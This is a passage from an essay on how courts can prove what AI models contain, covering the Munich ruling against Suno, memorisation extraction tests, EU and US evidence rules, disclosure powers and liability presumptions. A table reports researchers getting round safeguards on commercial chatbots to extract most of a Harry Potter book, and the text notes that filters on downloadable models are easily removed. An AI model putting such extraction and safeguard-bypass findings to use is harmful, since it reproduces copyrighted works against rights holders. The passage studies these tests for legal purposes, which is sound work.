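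Suno replied that its parameters held only learned patterns and had no room for even 1% of the training data. This is a weak answer to a claim about six songs. For a model trained on ten million songs, 1% would be 100,000 songs, and a model may memorise famous songs that appear often in its data while retaining almost nothing else.

Suno had a better point about the prompts. GEMA had entered 338 of them and repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. Suppose a model that had never encountered a song had a 1% chance of producing something similar from its lyrics alone. The chance of at least one such result in 176 attempts would be

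1 − 0.99¹⁷⁶ ≈ 83%

A single striking match proves little unless the examiner also reports how many attempts failed to produce one. The examiner should also try the same prompts on a model that cannot have learned the song. This second test matters more for melodies than for lyrics, because people may disagree about whether two tunes are alike, whereas a computer can compare two texts word by word.

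The court largely sided with GEMA. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some of the original and still count as copies, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison rebuts the objection that weights don't look like music, since the bytes of an MP3 file don't either. But an MP3 player plays the same song every time, while a generative model may reproduce it once in a hundred attempts or never. The result was the opposite of the Getty ruling, though The Freelance somewhat overstates the conflict in saying that the decision directly contradicted that ruling, given what Getty conceded.

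### How an extraction test works

An *extraction test* measures how readily a model reproduces a passage. The examiner gives the model the text that comes just before the passage and looks at how the model continues. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

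Each p is the probability of the correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Because these probabilities are multiplied together, a long passage can be unlikely even when each token is likely. If the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.98, the probability of 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the exact 50-token passage | Attempts needed for at least an even chance of one exact copy |
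|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About 800 trillion |

An examiner who can see these probabilities can run the passage through the model once and calculate the chance of an exact copy without generating any text. This works even when an exact copy would appear only once in a thousand attempts. An examiner with only a chat window has to prompt the model repeatedly and count the exact copies. The test can therefore be run with either kind of access, though many companies do not reveal token probabilities for their commercial models.

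Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 42% of the first Harry Potter book was in passages that the model would reproduce word for word at least half the time, which requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time.

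The results also varied widely between models. An older Llama model of similar size had memorised only 4.4% of the same Harry Potter book. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. A finding about one book in one model is therefore weak evidence about other books or models, so a court has to consider each work separately.

In a later result from the same study, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole Harry Potter book from the opening words of its first chapter. A sceptic could object that anyone who types 50 tokens from a novel already has the novel, but this has much less force here because the user supplied almost none of the text. The objection has some force for short prompts and targets, because the prompt narrows down what can follow.

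Researchers at Stanford and Yale then got long passages of books out of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Monitor's *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence* (2026) reports. In the study itself, *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) started with a short piece of a book and then kept asking the model to continue. They measured how much of the book came out in long, nearly exact blocks. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

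| Model | Did they have to get round its safeguards? | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its weights could contain much more of the book than its low figure suggests. All four models are older, and companies may have changed their training and safeguards since.

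### How easy extraction has to be

Legal scholars disagree about how much effort an examiner may use. In *The Files are in the Computer*, A. Feder Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) propose that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any method, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. They conclude that such a model is a copy under copyright law, even if no user ever sees the text.

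Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to be more practical and to find a copy only if it is "straightforward" to extract the work. They call this unsatisfying as policy, but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, and Cooper is an author of both book studies and both legal articles, so the work on this subject comes from a fairly small circle.)

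The choice between these tests would decide whether adding a filter can stop a model from counting as a copy. Suppose a chatbot blocks any answer that matches a known lyric. Users can no longer get the song by asking, so extraction is no longer straightforward, but the weights are unchanged and still give each token of the lyric a probability near 100%. The model might no longer count as a copy under the practical test, but it still would under the stricter definition.

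I think a court could reasonably treat a filter on a closed chatbot differently from one on a model that anyone can download, because users can easily remove the filter from a downloaded model. Changing the training would be a real remedy in both cases. For example, a developer can remove repeated copies of the same text from the training data, since models tend to memorise text that appears often.

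### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice may not settle any of this in its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

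Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles. He adds that EU law generally allows training on protected works under the exception for text and data mining. His discussion of "the trained model in itself" falls within this hypothetical part of the opinion. He warns that some of his views there are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. Those views would be weak authority for either side in the Munich appeal.

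The publisher's evidence shows how an extraction claim can fail. Someone had asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a 25-by-15-metre pool that the article never mentioned. Because Gemini invented this detail, it is poor evidence that the model had memorised anything.

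Even a perfect copy of the article would not have proved that the text was stored in Gemini's weights, because Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers and might have taken the text from the publisher's website. An examiner therefore has to switch off web access before an extraction test, or test the model separately from the chatbot.

At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google accepted that models might memorise text. Google's lawyer said that nobody could completely rule this out, but that there was no evidence of it for these articles, as Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. In *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), AFP expected a judgment in about six months and noted that the Court usually follows such opinions. If the Court follows this one, the legal status of the weights will stay open in the EU.

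### Whether weights contain personal data

Data protection authorities face almost the same question when they decide whether a model's weights contain personal data. If the weights do, whoever holds the model needs a legal basis for storing it, and individuals may be able to demand corrections or deletion.

In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which the authority did not regard as information about an identifiable person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. It would also be lawful to store a model even if its developer had broken the law while training it, provided nothing else made storing it unlawful.

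The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different approach in its Opinion 28/2024 that December, saying that authorities must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use. They can also look at the developer's documentation, including how well the model resisted attempts at extraction.

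Hamburg's argument is about the form in which a model stores information. Suno made much the same argument about music, and the Munich court's reply applies here too, since a compressed file doesn't contain readable names either. The Board's test seems better to me, both for this reason and because an examiner can carry it out.

Personal facts are often much shorter than lyrics, which makes a match less convincing. Suppose a model completes a person's nine-digit phone number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole number is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, compared with one in a billion for a random guess, which is strong evidence of memorisation. But if the model gives the right country of birth, it may have inferred it from the person's surname. To check, an examiner would need to ask about similar people who were not in the training data and compare the results.

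The Board's approach has had more influence on later guidance. The French authority, CNIL, built on it in July 2025 when it explained how developers should test their models and record the results. CNIL also suggested that a system using a model could fall outside data protection law if it has robust filters, which raises the problem of the blocked lyric again. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names removed may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can identify the people. The same weights might then have a different status for the developer, which has the training data, than for a customer that can only send queries. I am less sure how this would work for a model that anyone can download and attack.

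### Why outputs could prove an internal fact

The Munich court could tell what the model contained from its behaviour because a long text reproduced exactly has few possible sources. If the words were not in the prompt, the model did not fetch them from the web, and they are too long to guess, the model must contain the information in some form. The capability to infer cannot be established from behaviour in this way, as the two loan programs with identical answers showed.

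The law also helped GEMA, because it treats a copy as something from which people can perceive the work again, which is close to a description of behaviour. The court therefore did not need a circuit or any other account of how the model produces the lyrics. GEMA would probably have lost if copyright law had required the work to sit in an identifiable part of the weights.

The test is much better at proving that a model contains something than that it doesn't. A failed extraction may only mean that the examiner used the wrong prompt or that the model refused. Exact matching also misses close paraphrases, and one unlikely token can give an otherwise memorized passage a low score. If a model gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.999 each and one token 0.01, perhaps because the examiner's edition of a book spells a word differently, the passage scores below 1%. Checking the probability of each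 token would show that only one was unlikely.

Extracting a work from a model does not show where the developer got it. ChatGPT could have learned a song from a licensed database, a pirated one or hundreds of fan pages that each quote a verse. In the Suno case, the court also found that the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, which a melody extracted from the model could not have proved. Extraction also fails to detect works that helped to train a model without leaving a recognisable passage in it, probably including most authors' works.

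Measuring token probabilities can show that a model is able to recite a song, but it does not identify which weights to change to remove the song. A developer under a court order may therefore block the lyrics with a filter instead. To check whether the song had been removed from the model, a court would have to measure the probabilities again, because asking the chatbot for the lyrics would test only the filter.

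## Admissibility, access and burden of proof

The Munich judges accepted ChatGPT's answers and token probabilities as proof of what a model contained. In a US federal court, a judge would first have to decide whether the jury could hear about such a test. Good evidence about a system's internals can also fail because the company refuses access to the system, or because the party who needs the evidence has the burden of proof and falls just short of meeting it.

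### How American judges screen experts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets an expert testify only if the party calling the expert shows that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. It must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The current wording dates from 2023. Before then, many courts had left questions of reliability to juries, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Jesse Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules.

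In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five factors for judging whether expert testimony is reliable: whether the method has been tested, its error rate, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges can weigh the factors differently from case to case. New York's state courts, which might hear a dispute over the city's hiring law, still rely mainly on general acceptance.

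The Supreme Court also required the testimony to fit the dispute. An astronomer can use the phases of the moon to show how dark a night was, but not to show that someone behaved irrationally that night. A circuit could fail this requirement even if the analysis were flawless. Under New York City's rule, a computer must have at least partly identified the inputs and their relative importance. A circuit shows what the finished network does with its inputs but gives little evidence of who or what chose them.

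### Three kinds of evidence under the *Daubert* factors

| Factor | Circuit-based claim | Extraction test | Compute record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers can disable the circuit, but several different circuits may pass | Anyone with the model can repeat it | An examiner can compare two methods of estimating |
| Error rate | Unknown for real systems | Measurable for false matches | The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average |
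| Standards | None widely accepted | Common practice, but no agreed length or probability | Official counting rules |
| Peer review | Yes, with some contradictory results | Yes | For the formulas, not for a particular company's logs |
| General acceptance | Disputed | Fairly wide for exact text | Wide |

The circuit-based claim is the weakest of these. Mahale's flip rate would help an opposing lawyer challenge it, even though the flip rate is not an error rate, because nobody knows which circuit is right. Half of all pairs of circuits in that experiment shared about 4% of their connections or less, and one of the software's seven search methods did not run on its own standard task. The lawyer could ask the expert which other settings would have been reasonable, and what the circuit would have looked like under them.

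An expert could avoid most of these problems by claiming less. Karvonen and Marks, for example, removed the directions for race and gender from a model's internal activity and measured how interview rates changed. An expert can testify to that result without claiming to have found the mechanism, and can report the effect of a random edit for comparison. A judge would still check whether the conclusion goes much further than the data, since the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude opinions that do in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997).

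Extraction tests do much better, partly because an expert can measure how often they give false matches. The expert could run the test on one passage from each of 1,000 books published after the model's training ended. If no passage passes, the expert can be 95% confident that the rate of false matches is below about 0.3%, because

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A method with a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one false match. The expert would have to exclude new books that quote old ones. This calculation does not cover works that the test misses, so a defendant who offered a failed extraction as proof that its model contained nothing would find it harder to persuade the court.

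A compute record may be admissible without expert testimony. American judges usually admit a company's routine records if staff made them at the time of the events recorded, as a regular part of the business. They are more suspicious of documents written for a dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a train driver's statement about a crash because the railway had taken it for use in litigation, not for running trains. Daily logs from a computing cluster are therefore more likely to be admitted than an estimate that a developer prepares after an investigation begins. These limits matter less when a plaintiff uses a developer's own figure against the developer, since a party's statements are generally admissible against that party.

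The estimate is precise enough if its likely error would not move it across the threshold. Suppose an expert uses chip logs to estimate that a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's threshold. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the true figure is about 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is still above the threshold. But Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so if the expert had inferred the same figure that way, the true figure could easily be 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

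When US agencies decide cases themselves, they can generally consider evidence that a trial judge would exclude, but a court then reviews whether the evidence adequately supports the decision. An agency might therefore admit a weak claim based on a model's circuits, and a court might then overturn the decision for relying on it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. If an AI agent audits a hiring model and a technician who knows nothing about the agent's reliability brings its report to court, it is unclear whether the rule applies, because the technician offers no expert opinion. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 that would close this gap by requiring such "machine-generated evidence" to meet the same standards as expert testimony.

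Furman's committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers evidence "produced by artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The committee's explanatory note lists matters for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. The judge would also consider how much the opposing party has learned about how the system works.

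The note advises judges to exclude the evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how a system reached its result. But a party can overcome this if an expert describes how the machine was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This compromise is sensible, but it would be hard to meet with many of the tools that auditors might use on a neural network. For example, nobody can yet measure the error rate of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' plain-language descriptions of a model's thinking.

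The draft rule defines AI with only the first part of Congress's 2020 definition, but its note tells judges to consider the rest, which is the only part that mentions models. A party could therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply because its tool contains no model, and the judge would have to settle how the tool works before deciding whether to admit its output.

Rule 707 may never take effect. The committee originally voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department believed Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the rule could catch location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Others feared only rich litigants could afford the experts.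 Commentators who supported a rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

In May the committee decided to consult technology experts before sending the revised draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which campaigns on behalf of corporate defendants. The Boston meeting on 15 October opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early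 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

### Free assessment in European courts

Judges in most EU countries do not screen experts in this way. They usually hear the evidence without a jury and decide how much weight to give it. Under Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, for example, judges decide according to their own conviction after considering the whole case, and must give their reasons. They often appoint an expert instead of relying only on those the parties hire.

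EU law can limit this freedom. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis after being vaccinated against hepatitis B, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a connection. The Court of Justice held that a national judge could still find that the vaccine was defective and had caused the disease from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing of the illness and the lack of any family history of it. But national law could not treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof.

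A European judge could therefore consider a circuit-based claim alongside design documents, emails and black-box test results, and give the claim a little weight. This suits evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive. However, a judge without technical training may be impressed by a picture of a circuit, and no preliminary hearing on error rates will have exposed its weaknesses. A court-appointed expert reduces this risk only if the expert can explain the method, an issue that has now come before the Court of Justice.

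### Must an expert explain the whole algorithm?

In Case C-245/25, a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, an expert prepared a report using software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia District Court asks, among other things, whether an expert must give "a full account of the algorithm for all the calculations and assumptions made".

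EU Law Radar sees a dilemma in whether an expert must fully explain the algorithm behind simulation software. If so, no one could use proprietary software in court, because no vendor would disclose that much. If not, the expert has to explain only as much as the software licence allows. This seems too pessimistic, since a vendor could show the algorithm to the judge or a second expert under a duty of confidentiality. The second expert could also run the simulation on accidents whose course is known, which would reveal more about its accuracy than a complete description of the algorithm.

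The Sofia court also asks whether the software is a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar reads this literally as excluding software used by an expert, although an error does the same damage whoever runs the program. A prior question is whether the software is an AI system, because the Bulgarian judge describes software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and software can do the first without the second. A simulator that only solves equations of motion written by engineers would probably not infer anything, in which case the AI Act would not apply.

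The other Bulgarian case, C-806/24, began when the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer argues that Yettel's automatic billing falls under Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The Bulgarian court referred 17 questions. The most far-reaching is whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from a company (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Another is whether a customer should have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after going to court.

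The customer's argument from the AI Act looks weak, because billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III and a program that multiplies minutes by a price follows rules that people wrote. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) argued in May that neither Bulgarian case could yet succeed under Article 86, and the start date of the rules for Annex III systems has since moved to December 2027. The Court of Justice might therefore decline to answer the most interesting questions. Neither case appears to have produced an opinion or a ruling so far.

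### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice has already answered a similar question under data protection law. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused to explain the result fully, citing trade secrets. The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

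In February 2025 the Court ruled in Case C-203/22 that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it. The company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

A company can easily give such an explanation for a scorecard. It could tell a rejected applicant that a clean payment record would have added 21 points and brought the total above the pass mark, and an expert could check this by hand. For a complicated model, many explanations are possible, and Bordt and colleagues warned that the company could choose the most flattering one.

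The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a rule that always favours the company. This procedure is the best available answer to EU Law Radar's dilemma, but it helps only if the authority or court has someone who can understand the material.

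The customer's right to learn whether automated decision-making exists has limited value for proving that a rule applies. A company that believes its recruiters make the real decisions will answer that there is none. An outsider would then need the records of how recruiters used the scores.

### What authorities may demand

Regulators have much stronger powers than a rejected applicant, but the powers depend on what kind of system they are investigating:

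| Legal basis | Who can use it | What they can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documentation and data sets for high-risk systems; source code | For source code: a reasoned request, after other checks have fallen short |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on product surveillance | National authorities | Technical documents, embedded software, unannounced inspections, samples to reverse-engineer | Access to embedded software must be necessary to assess compliance |
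| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and other information about general-purpose models | A request stating its purpose and a deadline |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including source code | Documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |

Companies that give national authorities false or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% for giving false or misleading information or for refusing access.

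The documentation for a high-risk system has to describe the development methods, the origin of the training data and the computing resources used, and include dated and signed test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. An authority investigating a scorecard declared as high-risk could therefore probably find out who or what set its bins.

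Providers classify their own systems first. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Digital Omnibus, simplified what providers have to register when they decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk, but they must still document that assessment. If a provider decided that its product is not an AI system at all, there is no such document to request.

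An authority that doubts this decision would have to rely on the product surveillance powers. The company might object that those powers cover only products regulated by EU law, so the authority must first prove that the company's program is an AI system. That requirement would be circular, because the authority needs the records to find out whether it is one. A court would probably let the authority ask for enough information to decide whether the AI Act applies, but might be reluctant to approve an unannounced inspection on a vague suspicion.

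Reverse-engineering a sample would not settle the matter for the recruitment spreadsheet, since its weights do not record where they came from.

The Digital Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office exclusively responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and for those embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office has the powers of a national surveillance authority, with extra rules on information requests and inspections. It cannot use a more general power to avoid the limits in those rules. The Commission may adopt further procedures on matters such as access to the case file and the negotiated disclosure of confidential information.

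The Commission's procedure for evaluating general-purpose models has been in force only since August 2026, so there has been little time to test it. Because each decision requesting access must specify the tools and conditions, officials have to plan their experiment before they have seen the model. To repeat Karvonen and Marks's experiment, an examiner would need permission to change the model's internal activity as well as read it. If the decision mentioned only API queries, the company could reasonably refuse that access.

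### When a court presumes the missing fact

Lawmakers can also reduce the need for such evidence. The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption already does this for high-impact capabilities. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also does it for people injured by software, because it treats software as a product whether or not it uses AI. An injured person therefore doesn't have to prove that a program infers. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

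The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so that the claimant does not receive long, unexplained logs.

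The court then presumes certain facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
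| The product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If an app tells a diabetic patient to inject ten times the usual dose of insulin, and the patient ends up in hospital with low blood sugar, the patient does not have to show whether a neural network or a misplaced decimal point was responsible. This is because the malfunction is obvious and low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin. The manufacturer could still defend itself by proving that the patient entered the wrong blood sugar reading.

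A dose that was 15% too high would be a harder case. The patient would probably need the last presumption in the table, and would have to show that a defect was likely. An expert could enter the same readings again and compare the recommended doses with medical guidelines. According to the directive's recitals, the patient does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make the case difficult to prove. Black-box evidence could therefore be enough to shift the burden of proof to the party with white-box access.

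The AI Act's definition can matter again when the patient uses the presumption about safety rules. If the patient relies on a breach of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the manufacturer can reply that the app is not an AI system. The patient could avoid that argument by relying on a breach of the medical device rules instead.

This directive will not help most people rejected by a scorecard or a hiring program. It imposes liability for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for a refused loan or job, or for discrimination by itself. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive with disclosure duties and presumptions for a wider range of claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

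Equality law fills part of this gap with a much older presumption. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer paid women about 7% less than men on average, under a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how their salaries had been calculated. The Court of Justice ruled that in such a system, once women had shown a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its practice was not discriminatory, and the women did not have to identify the cause of the difference. A group of rejected applicants could use the same reasoning against a hiring program, if they could get the data needed to show a difference.

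Getting the data is often the hardest part. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant wanted to know whom the employer had hired and why. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national judge could count the employer's complete refusal to disclose it as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

### Firms that cannot prove a negative

Companies object that presumptions can punish firms that have done nothing wrong. A lender whose analyst chose the bins by hand may be unable to prove, even with cryptography, that nobody looked at a decision tree first. If a law presumed that every scorecard was an AI system until its maker proved otherwise, a lender without that proof would have its scorecard treated as one.

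The usual reply is that companies hold the records, or could have kept them. An analyst can easily save dated worksheets, whereas an outsider may be unable to reconstruct the work at all. Putting the burden on the outsider also rewards companies for deleting their logs. The lender does not need certainty to rebut a presumption. Worksheets and credible testimony from the analyst might be enough, even though neither rules out that the analyst secretly looked at a tree.

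How many innocent firms a presumption catches depends largely on what triggers it. Suppose 100 lenders say that people chose their bins, but 20 of them copied the bins from a tree. Of the 80 honest lenders, 60 kept worksheets. A presumption against all 100 would wrongly catch the 20 honest lenders without worksheets. Suppose instead that the authority must first produce some evidence of copying, such as a message between employees or oddly precise bin boundaries, and can do so against 15 of the copiers and 4 honest lenders. If one of those 4 has no worksheet, the presumption wrongly catches only that lender. It also misses 5 copiers, and it catches the other 15 only if none of them can forge a convincing worksheet.

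The new liability rules follow this second approach, because a claimant must make the claim plausible before the court orders disclosure. That answers most of the objection for new products whose makers know what to record, but less of it for a model built years ago by staff who have left, or for a small employer that rents its hiring software. The employer may never have had the development records, so a presumption would work better if it applied to the vendor, or if the employer could require the vendor to provide the records.

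A presumption also needs a duty to keep records, because otherwise companies can discard them before anyone asks for them. US federal judges may presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable only if a party should have kept them because litigation was foreseeable, and destroyed them to deprive its opponent of them. The spreadsheet's maker could delete its training logs on the day the product went on sale, long before any dispute, and a judge might then have no ground to presume that the logs were unfavourable.
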